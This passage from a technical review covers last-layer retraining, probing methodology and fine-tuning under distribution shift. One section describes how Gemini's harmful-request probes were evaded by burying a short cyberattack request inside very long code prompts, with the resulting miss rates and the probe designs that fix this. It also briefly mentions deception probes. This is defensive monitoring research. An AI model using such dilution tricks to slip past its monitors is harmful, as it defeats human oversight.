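| ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| The dataset only | 53.9 | 85.0 |

On Waterbirds, ImageNet pretraining provides most of the useful features, probably because ImageNet contains many bird species and the Waterbirds training set has fewer than 5,000 images. On CelebA, training on the dataset itself matters more. So the control result in the domain experiment, that pretrained features weren't enough, doesn't hold for every dataset.

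### Why the refitting data need to be balanced

LaBonte and colleagues (2023) found that retraining the head on held-out data improved worst-group accuracy even though that data was as unbalanced as the training set, and called this a "free lunch". In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the result but largely withdrew it.

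Their first idea involved neural collapse, in which the activations of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class mean. The largest groups dominate that mean, so a head trained on collapsed activations might classify the small groups poorly. Held-out examples don't collapse in the same way, so a new head trained on them might do better.

To test this, Hill and colleagues measured the ratio of the spread of activations within classes to the spread between classes. Under neural collapse, this ratio approaches zero. On all four datasets above, the ratio fell in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The ratios for training and held-out data also stayed within a factor of ten of each other. Neural collapse therefore can't explain much of the benefit.

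Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, which is the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups, between 0.05 and 1. They set it separately for the network's training data and the refitting data, and kept the amount of data constant. For a fair comparison, they gave the networks without refitting the held-out examples as extra training data.

Refitting the head clearly helped only when the refitting data were better balanced than the original training data, and it hurt when they were less balanced. A head refitted at a given group ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio. Across ratios, their worst-group accuracies correlated above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Better balance did not help on MultiNLI, where worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. Hill and colleagues explain this by citing earlier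 evidence that the best mixture for MultiNLI contains more of the majority groups.

The "free lunch" mostly disappears under these conditions. On Waterbirds, the earlier experiment used the standard validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, it compared the refitted head against networks trained with a class-balancing method that works badly on those datasets, so the baseline was weak.

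Some methods improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, by Qiu and colleagues (2023), gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original classifier assigned to the correct class. It also adjusts for class size. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as an example from the same class with p = 0.9. Minority examples tend to have low p, so the new head learns more from them. Hill and colleagues conclude that this implicit balancing explains most of the method's success.

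Refitting the head works better when the refitting data are balanced and the network hasn't already trained on them. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% by refitting on a balanced subset of the training set. When they removed the blond men from the network's training data and used them only to refit the head, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%. The refitting data were balanced both times. The difference is probably because a network can memorise a small group it trains on, so the activations for those examples differ from those for new examples from the same group.

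### Heads on earlier layers

All these experiments refit the head on the last layer's activations. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, tested whether an earlier layer would work better. They froze publicly available networks, fitted a linear head at each layer with target labels, and compared the best earlier layer with the last layer before the network's own head.

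CMNIST consists of coloured digits whose colours have a different relation to the label in the target data. CIFAR-10C and CIFAR-100C are small photographs with added noise and other distortions, and MultiCelebA is a version of CelebA with several surface cues. The figures are gains in percentage points from using the best earlier layer, measured by worst-group accuracy for MultiCelebA and ordinary accuracy for the rest:

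| Dataset | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | +16.8 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-10C | +6.3 | +1.3 |
| CIFAR-100C | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| MultiCelebA | +6.3 | not given |

The larger gains suggest that the last layer of a ResNet can lose information useful on the target data. Non-linear heads gave similar results, as did a comparison that controlled for the number of features in each layer. Gains of a point or two are less convincing, because the best of several layers will often beat one particular layer by chance.

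Uselis and Oh also fitted heads on source data alone. Using the best earlier layer raised worst-group accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds, from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA and from 20.8% to 46.0% on MultiCelebA, compared with a last-layer head fitted on the same data. They call this setting "zero-shot", but they chose the layer and the training settings by accuracy on a labelled target validation set. Someone with no target labels wouldn't know which of the eight layers in each ResNet to pick, since layer 7 worked well on Waterbirds and layer 5 on CelebA.

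In the same experiments, just refitting the last layer on source data improved worst-group accuracy over the original head. This seems to conflict with Hill and colleagues' finding that refitting on data that is no better balanced doesn't help. The target validation set may explain this difference too, since Uselis and Oh used it to tune the new heads, while Hill and colleagues fitted theirs with no penalty on the weights.

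Earlier layers may transfer better because their activations change less between source and target data. For each group, Uselis and Oh compared the average distance between training and test examples with the average distance among the training examples. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, test examples from minority groups were unusually far from the training examples at the last layer, but much less so at earlier ones. A head fitted on source activations from an earlier layer therefore receives inputs more like its training data when it classifies a new minority example.

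### How many target labels are enough?

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the Waterbirds head, which has 2,048 weights, on only about 500 balanced images. They used a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and without it worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. They also refit the head on balanced subsets of the training set. The smallest of the four groups has 56 images, so each subset had 224. Averaged over ten such subsets, the head reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy.

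Labeled images from the smallest group are in short supply. Ten more of them would add forty images to the balanced set, while another thousand pictures of landbirds on land would add none.

More labels may not help if they come from the wrong distribution. Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted heads on ImageNet pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds, which made the heads much better at recognising objects on unusual backgrounds. But even with 45,000 refitting images, the heads improved only slightly on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, because the background isn't the main way those images differ from ImageNet.

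The best layer can also depend on the number of labels. Uselis and Oh repeated their ResNet comparison with only part of the target data. The figures are again the advantage of the best earlier layer over the last, in points:

| Dataset | Part of the target data used | With that part | With all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | up to 3% | +5.7 | +0.1 |
| MultiCelebA | up to 3% | +27.0 | +6.3 |
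| CMNIST | 25% | +12 | +16.8 |
| CIFAR-10C | 25% | +3.6 | +6.3 |
| CIFAR-100C | 25% | +1.0 | +1.6 |

On Waterbirds, the last layer catches up with earlier layers once there are enough labels. It already contained the information, but the head needed more examples to learn to use it. On CMNIST, the last layer falls further behind as labels increase, so a shortage of labels can't be the main problem. Uselis and Oh conclude that earlier layers help most when target labels are scarce, but their results support this only for the datasets where the mix of groups changes.

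### Very long prompts to Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attacks in the training data were under 10,000 tokens long. The long test prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, and the attacks among them had a harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of code.

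A linear probe that averages its scores over all the tokens missed 99.1% of these long attacks, because averaging dilutes a short harmful request. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt gets only 1/9,000 of the weight in the average. An attention probe still missed 87.9%. Its token weights must add up to 1, so a huge number of tokens with small weights can together outweigh the few important ones.

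One remedy is to use the highest token score instead of the average. The MultiMax probe does this, with several sets of weights that each choose their own highest-scoring token. But in a long benign prompt, some token is much more likely to score high by chance. If token scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 would be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a million about 4.9. A threshold chosen on short prompts would then cause too many false alarms on long ones.

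Kramár and colleagues found a compromise in what they call a rolling-means attention probe. It calculates a weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single odd token matters less. All figures are percentages:

| Probe | Long prompts in training? | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
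| Linear, averaged | no | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Attention | no | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention | yes | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| MultiMax | no | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| Rolling-means attention | no | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Adding long prompts to the training data almost eliminates the misses, with no change to the probe's design or to Gemini. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts that long don't fit in the accelerators' memory. The rolling-means probe does nearly as well without any long training examples.

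Kramár and colleagues also combine the error rates on nine test sets, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Training on long prompts reduces the attention probe's combined error from 3.53% to 2.38%. The rolling-means probe has an error of 2.64%, so changing the design alone achieves 77% of that reduction. Another design, found by the automated search system AlphaEvolve, has an error of 2.53% and achieves 87%.

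Some of the original failure may come from the threshold, which Kramár and colleagues chose using short prompts. The attention probe flagged no long benign prompts but missed most long attacks, so a lower threshold might have caught some of those attacks.

Fixing a probe's failures on long prompts doesn't fix its other failures. In some attacks, a user starts with innocent questions and becomes malicious over several turns. The attention probe missed 35.9% of these attacks before training on long prompts and 29.3% afterwards, and the rolling-means probe missed 26.3%, although the training data for all three included such conversations. These results informed the probes that Google now uses to monitor Gemini.

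### When refitting fails

A new head can only use features that the network computes. The clearest failure in these experiments is the Waterbirds network trained without ImageNet. Refitting the head raised its worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to 53.9%, which is still close to chance for two classes. The supervised network that learned digits but not the photographs beside them fails for the same reason.

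A surface cue has to be very strong to prevent a network from learning anything else. In ColorMNIST, which resembles CMNIST, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network to sort digits into five classes, each of which usually had its own colour. They then refitted the head on digits with random colours. A network trained without the colour cue had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%, which serves as the ceiling for the recovered share:

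| Training digits with their class's usual colour | Original head | Refitted head | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 | 93% |
| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 | 93% |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 | 95% |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 | 82% |

Even when colour predicted the class perfectly, the network learned enough about shape for a new head to recover most of the loss. But digits have simple shapes. Objects in ordinary photographs are harder to recognise by shape, and networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture instead. When shape and texture indicate different classes, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin, a standard ResNet-50 picks the shape's class in only 21.4% of the cases where it picks one of the two. Refitting its head on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.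 The new head achieved only 21% of the gain from training the whole network.

Refitting can also fail when the network has computed the right feature but a linear head can't read it at the chosen layer. This seems to have happened on CMNIST, where a head fitted to an earlier layer of the same frozen network was 16.8 points more accurate. A poor result at the last layer is a reason to try other layers before retraining the network. If all of them do badly, and adding target labels doesn't help, the network probably never learned the feature in a form that a linear head can use.

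## What does a successful retraining show about the original network?

Refitting a head on a frozen network changes which parts of the representation the head uses, but not the representation itself. A high recovered share is therefore evidence about the original network, but some of the conclusions people draw from it need other experiments to support them.

### "The information is present"

If a linear head retrained on labeled target data scores well on held-out target examples, then some direction in that layer's activations separates the classes in those data. The score doesn't show that the same direction works on other data, or that anyone could have found it without the labels.

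The claim means very little without the word "linear". *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves everything about the input. The raw text of a request also contains the information about whether it is harmful, so the important difference is how much processing the head must do to extract it.

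### "The network had already computed the property"

A refitted head may itself have learned part of the task. Hewitt and Liang studied this with part-of-speech tagging. Their probes used activations from ELMo, a language model from 2018, to assign each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. A probe could do well by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag, even if ELMo didn't represent parts of speech.

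To measure how well a probe can memorise, they built a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar is useless here, and the probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, in per cent:

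| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points over the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorises a lot. Shrinking the hidden layer and training on fewer sentences both reduced this memorisation, but dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not.

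The larger probe and the linear probe also made different mistakes. In the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe tended to label "Systems" as a plural proper noun, but the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two cues, the final "s" and the word's place in a name. A linear probe is less able to combine cues like this.

A second method is to fit the same probe to an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's upper layers with layers whose weights were random, but kept its trained word vectors underneath. The last column below is a harder task, in which the probe has to find the word that each word grammatically depends on:

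| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Grammatical dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 79.9 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 84.5 |

A probe on the trained second layer predicts real tags only 0.3 points better than one on random weights, so training seems to have added almost nothing by that measure. But the probe on the trained layer is also 10.5 points worse at memorising random tags. Word identity is harder to read from that layer, so the probe probably gets its accuracy from something closer to parts of speech. For dependencies, the benefit of training is obvious without a control task.

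A refitted head can be checked the same way, by fitting it with the same target labels on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If it does equally well there, the recovery is no evidence that the network learned the property in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues' comparison with features that were only pretrained was a milder version of this test.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels must be due to the probe alone. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on random tags. By the usual reading, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The labels are random, but they depend on word identity, which the representation contains. Selectivity therefore measures the probe and the representation together, and a low value doesn't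 prove that the probe alone is responsible for the accuracy.

Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the difference between two accuracies with the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels, given the representation. A probe that has to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags needs a long description, even if its accuracy is high. A rougher way to apply the same idea to refitting is to vary the number of target labels. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work in which untrained networks nearly matched trained ones until the researchers reduced the probe's training set, which widened the gap. A head that recovers most of the lost accuracy from 50 labels is better evidence about the network than one that needs 50,000.

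The control has to test for the shortcut a head might take, which is not always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning help when researchers insert them into a run that answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes had higher AUROCs than these control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5-7B. For harmful requests, a similar control could shuffle the labels within groups of prompts that share a template.

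Text-only baselines leave out the network entirely. Eugenie Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell apart two ways of asking a moral question. One appeals to a rule ("Given the social rule that…") and the other to outcomes ("Considering the outcomes and effects…"). On test questions built from the same templates as the training questions, the probe was perfect, and so was a classifier that used only weighted word counts. The second column gives the accuracy on 32 questions that Shi wrote by hand with new phrasings:

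| Classifier | Same templates | New phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 1.000 | 0.594 |
| Counts of single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Counts of word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Hand-written list of keywords | 0.879 | 0.750 |

Shi reports that the probe beat the better word-count classifier by 0.156, but that is its lead over the worse one. It beat the better one by 0.094, or three questions out of 32. The 95% interval for the probe's accuracy runs from about 0.42 to 0.74, which includes chance accuracy. The keyword list did better than the probe, so on this evidence the probe may detect little more than wording.

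A text-only classifier used as a baseline for refitting should be trained on the same target labels as the refitted head. If a classifier trained on word counts recovers as much as the head trained on activations, the recovery is weak evidence that the network computed anything relevant.

### "The network uses the property"

A head can detect a property that the rest of the network doesn't use. To test whether the network depends on it, researchers remove the property from the activations and check whether the network's own output gets worse.

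Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They used a method called iterative nullspace projection:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the probe's directions. For a single direction ŵ of length one, this replaces each activation vector h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its directions too, and repeat.
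4. Stop when the latest probe does no more than a point better than always guessing the most common class.

They then passed the altered activations from BERT's last layer to its word-prediction head. Removing directions can do damage whatever they contain, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, and before any removal it predicted about 94% of words correctly. That figure is so high because in this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

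| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Most common class | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | With random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
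| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe can detect where phrases start quite well, but removing that information didn't hurt word prediction. Removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction, though six is a small sample.

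The damage from removing part-of-speech information also made linguistic sense. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the target word hidden, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

Damage from removing a property's directions is much better evidence that the network uses the property than a probe's accuracy is. But the removed directions may also contain other things that correlate with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the property's labels back to BERT as extra inputs and trained the output layer to use them. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, where the removal had left 30 of the 768 dimensions. They also warn against ranking properties by damage, because each removal took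 a different number of directions.

A negative result applies only to the layer and setting tested. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the target word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, and later layers aren't linear. When the word was visible and coarse part-of-speech information was removed from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover it with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

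Removing only one probe's direction, a shortcut many researchers take, can leave the property in the activations, as *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows. Suppose the activations contain the label y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a refitted one recovers the label perfectly from the second coordinate. The network's output collapses if the network uses the first coordinate and doesn't change if it uses the second. The property is still present in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs it.

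Refitted probes recovered in this way in every case Jiang checked. The networks were small models trained on simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. On that task and one that involves tracking reorderings of three objects, removing one direction reduced the networks' performance by at most 4.9%. Removing directions until probes failed or 100 directions were gone reduced performance by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Random removals of the same size reduced it by less than 4%.

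Some of that damage was to be expected, because the property was the answer the networks had learned to output, and in most cases Jiang removed it at the last layer. Even so, one trained copy of a network solved the task as well as before, although no linear probe could read the property after the removal. On larger pretrained models, 256 removals usually weren't enough to reduce a probe's accuracy to chance.

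Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, instead of removing it, and looking for a change in the output. Shi steered Qwen with the direction that separates rule-based from outcome-based questions, and the model's preference for "acceptable" over "unacceptable" moved 2.2 to 2.7 times as far as with two random directions. This shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that they rely on it in ordinary use. The details are also uncertain, because the paper reports the average effect on one group of questions as +2.0 in one place and −1.1 in another, apparently for the same layer and strength.

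Removing the same direction had almost no selective effect, which Shi attributes to redundant copies of the information elsewhere in the network. That may be right, but Jiang's argument implies a single removal could give this result whether or not the model depends on the information.

A direction can also predict well without being useful for steering. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, but the general direction, which worked across all domains, lowered them by about 7%. The general direction was fitted partly to sycophantic lies, so it may be poorly suited to a test of factual knowledge. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may still be good enough for monitoring, even if the network doesn't use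 them.

Someone who wants to catch harmful requests needs scores that separate them from benign ones, and it may not matter whether the chatbot uses the direction the probe uses. This is a reasonable reply to much of the criticism of probes, but the scores have to be reliable on the traffic the monitor will receive. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may get past even a probe trained on very varied data. A monitor's success also doesn't justify saying that the chatbot "knew" a request was harmful and answered anyway, because that is a claim about what the network uses.

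### "The new head reads the same feature as the old one"

Both heads can be run on the same activations, so they are easy to compare. The simplest check is to apply the refitted head to the source data. In the two-feature example, the head refitted to the reversed cue recovers all the lost performance on the target but is no better than chance on the source. It still uses the harm feature, so the two heads can share a feature even when the refitted head fails this check.

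Good performance on both datasets isn't conclusive either, because different features can predict the same label. Ying and colleagues removed the directions that predict one kind of truth, such as empirical truth, and retrained probes on the other kinds. Using other directions, the new probes still classified their own data perfectly, but many no longer transferred to some of the other domains.

The Mahalanobis cosine offers another check by comparing the two heads' scores on the same examples. But two accurate heads will have correlated scores because both follow the label. Suppose one head reads only the harm feature and another only the violent words. On balanced source data, their scores have a correlation of 0.5, but among the harmful requests alone, or the benign ones alone, the correlation is 0. Calculating the correlation within each class is therefore a better test of whether the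 heads read the same thing.

The ordinary cosine between weight vectors is harder to interpret, as Shi's results illustrate. Shi trained the probe for question style on three sources of moral scenarios and tested it on a fourth, then compared its direction with that of a probe trained on all four:

| Source left out | Accuracy on it | Cosine with the probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
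| ETHICS, commonsense | 1.000 | 0.777 |
| Moral Stories | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| ETHICS, deontology | 0.517 | 0.835 |

On the deontology questions, the probe did no better than guessing, although its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.835 with the full probe's. Shi attributes the failure to the wording, since both styles of deontology question begin with "Given that". Shi takes the cosine similarity as a sign that the direction is stable.

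The cosine supports little of that. The two probes share most of their training data, so we would expect them to be similar whatever happens on the fourth source. The missing comparison is between the original probe and a head refitted on the deontology questions alone. If the refitted head were accurate and pointed the same way, the original probe might only have needed a new threshold. If it were accurate but pointed in a different direction, the network would be distinguishing the two styles differently in that source. The cosines also don't track accuracy, since the lowest one goes with a perfect score.

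### Explanations made after refitting

Refitting a head can also change explanations of a classifier's decisions. Attribution methods score each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a prediction, and display the scores as a heat map. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Probe* that these maps depend heavily on how the head was trained, even when the network beneath it is frozen.

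The researchers compared two loss functions, cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, applies a softmax to the scores for all the classes, so only the differences between scores matter. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so the size of each score matters too.

To evaluate the maps, they arranged images of different classes in a grid and asked for an explanation of one class at a time. The measure is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the correct image. These are the percentages for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a score back through the network, on ResNet-50 networks pretrained in four ways:

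| Pretraining | Cross-entropy head | Binary cross-entropy head |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52 | 92 |
| MoCov2 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |

In the experiments with vision transformers, changing the loss used to train the head changed accuracy by about a point at most, but the attribution maps still improved by 0.4 to 15.7 points, depending on the network and the attribution method. Two other methods, GradCAM and Input×Gradient, didn't improve consistently on standard networks.

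Gairola and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the softmax. If we add the same vector to the weights of every class, all the scores for an image change by the same amount and the probabilities stay the same. For example, if two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an image has activations (2, 1), the scores are 2 and 1, and the first class gets a probability of 0.73. Adding (5, 5) to both weight vectors makes the scores 17 and 16, and the probability is still 0.73. But the first class's score used to come entirely from the first activation, and now 5 of its 17 points come from the second. In one of their examples, two heads that make identical predictions put 65.7% and 11.9% of the attribution on the correct image.

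Training with cross-entropy alone does not favor any of these heads over the others. Adding a penalty on the weights selects one for its small weights, regardless of how good its explanations are. Training with binary cross-entropy removes the ambiguity, because adding a constant to every score then changes the predictions.

If a heat map moves from the background to the bird after refitting, the new head may have stopped using the background, or the change may come from a different loss or penalty. A fair comparison requires training both heads with the same loss and settings. With a softmax head, it also helps to explain the difference between two classes' scores instead of one score alone, because anything added equally to both cancels out.

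## How does retraining the whole network change its representation?

After fine-tuning, a network's activations often separate the classes better on data similar to the fine-tuning set, but the head may no longer match the activations that other inputs produce.

### How a poor head distorts good features

Kumar and colleagues consider a network whose pretrained features already suit both the source and the target data. Someone adds a new head, fine-tunes everything on source data alone, and applies the result to the target. The new head starts with random weights or zeros, and the damage happens while it is still wrong:

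1. The head's errors on source examples send a training signal back into the network.
2. This signal changes the features of source examples and of inputs that resemble them.
3. The features of very different inputs stay roughly as they were.
4. The head settles on weights that fit the changed features, and those weights are wrong for the unchanged ones.

They call this feature distortion, and they analyse it in a two-layer linear network with output v·(Bx). The matrix B turns an input x into features, and v is the head. With a squared error, a training example xᵢ with error eᵢ changes the features of any other input x by an amount proportional to

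eᵢ v (xᵢ·x)

If x is at right angles to every training example, its features never change.

Suppose the input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the network has a single feature. The right answer and the pretrained feature are both x₁ + x₂, so the correct head weight is v = 1. In the source data, x₂ is always 0. Training only the head takes v to 1, which gives the right answer for every input.

Fine-tuning from v = 0 also changes b, the feature's weight on x₁. The weight on x₂ stays at 1 because no source example affects it. With very small training steps, v and b grow together while b² − v² stays at 1. Training stops when v·b = 1, at v = 0.79 and b = 1.27. All the source predictions are then right, but the prediction for the target input (0, 1) is 0.79 instead of 1. If v starts at 2, it ends at 1.82, which is also the prediction for (0, 1).

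Stopping earlier wouldn't help, because v never passes through 1 in either case. The main theorem extends this to larger linear networks. If the pretrained features are good enough and the target data vary in directions that the source data don't cover, the target error stays above a positive minimum throughout fine-tuning. This minimum is higher when the starting head is worse and lower when the pretrained features are worse. If the features are bad enough, the theorem no longer guarantees a positive minimum. On source data, fine-tuning does better than training only a new head, because it can also correct imperfect features.

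The remedy is to train the head first, with the network frozen, and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the head is already at 1 when fine-tuning starts, so there is no error and nothing changes. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the pretrained features are perfect. But training the head alone would be enough in that case, so the evidence for real networks has to come from experiments.

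### Results on ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on ten pairs of source and target data. In DomainNet, for example, the source images are sketches and the target images are photographs, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 is a close imitation of its source dataset, CIFAR-10. All training used source labels only, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

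| What they trained | Source, average | Target, average | DomainNet target | CIFAR-10.1 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Whole network, new head | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuning's average loss of 7 points on target data comes mostly from three datasets. It was 18 to 24 points worse than head-only training on DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and 2.5 to 6 points worse on five others. It was better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two targets that most resemble their source. Training the head first gave the best target accuracy on nine datasets and was within the margin of error on the tenth.

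Further checks support the explanation. Fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for head-only training, even when Kumar and colleagues used target labels to decide when to stop fine-tuning. When they started from a network with worse pretrained features, fine-tuning did better than head-only training on one of the animal datasets, which is consistent with the theory.

The measurements of the features are less clear. On the same animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of source images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of target images by 0.0167. Source features moved farther, as predicted, but target features moved almost 90% as far, whereas in the linear model they can stay fixed. Training the head before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 0.001.

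*Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) found head-first training ineffective in most of its experiments on vision transformers, and attributed this to the small amount of fine-tuning data.

### When fine-tuning improves the features of absent classes

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, took a classifier trained on many classes, fine-tuned it on about half of them in a new style of image, and tested it on all of them in that style. For instance, a classifier trained on photographs might be fine-tuned and tested on sketches. Accuracy on the absent classes, the ones missing from the fine-tuning data, fell sharply.

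Mai and colleagues used a nearest-class-mean test to find out whether the features caused the problem. They ran labelled images from every class through the network, scaled each feature vector to length one, and averaged the vectors for each class. They then assigned each new image to the class with the nearest average. This test ignores the trained head, so its result depends only on the features. Because it requires labelled images of the absent classes, it can diagnose the problem but can't fix it for someone who lacks those images.

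Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the absent classes in this test from 32.5% to 50.5% on the two ImageNet variants, and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home. The features had improved even for classes the network never saw during fine-tuning.

The damage was in the scale of the head's scores, which were too low for classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Suppose a network whose fine-tuning data included cats and dogs, but not trucks or buses, is given a sketch of a truck. It might score cat 9, dog 6, truck 7 and bus 4. Truck scores higher than bus, but the network predicts cat. Adding a constant γ = 3 to the score of every absent class raises truck to 10 and bus to 7, so the network predicts truck.

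One constant can be enough because fine-tuning lowers the absent classes' scores by similar amounts. No training example belongs to any of those classes, so training pushes all their weight vectors in nearly the same direction, and their scores stay in the same order relative to one another.

Mai and colleagues tried two ways to choose γ without any images of the absent classes. One uses the average gap between the two groups' scores on the fine-tuning data. The other treats some of the fine-tuning classes as if they were absent and looks for the γ that balances the two groups. They also chose γ on the test labels, to see how well a single constant could do. All figures are percentages of correct predictions:

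| Classifier | ImageNet variants, trained classes | ImageNet variants, absent classes | Office-Home, trained classes | Office-Home, absent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.5 | 23.8 | 61.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 | 3.5 | 88.3 | 22.4 |
| γ from the score gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 87.7 | 44.9 |
| γ from pretend-absent classes | 60.1 | 54.0 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
| γ chosen on test labels | 73.6 | 47.6 | 79.1 | 66.9 |
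| Fine-tuned on all classes | 72.4 | 69.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 |

On Office-Home, a single constant, γ, recovers nearly all the accuracy lost on the absent classes. But the classifier is still much less accurate than one trained on those classes, and the right γ is hard to find without them. On a third group of datasets, choosing γ by treating some classes as if they were absent lowered accuracy over all classes from 62.8% to 57.4%.

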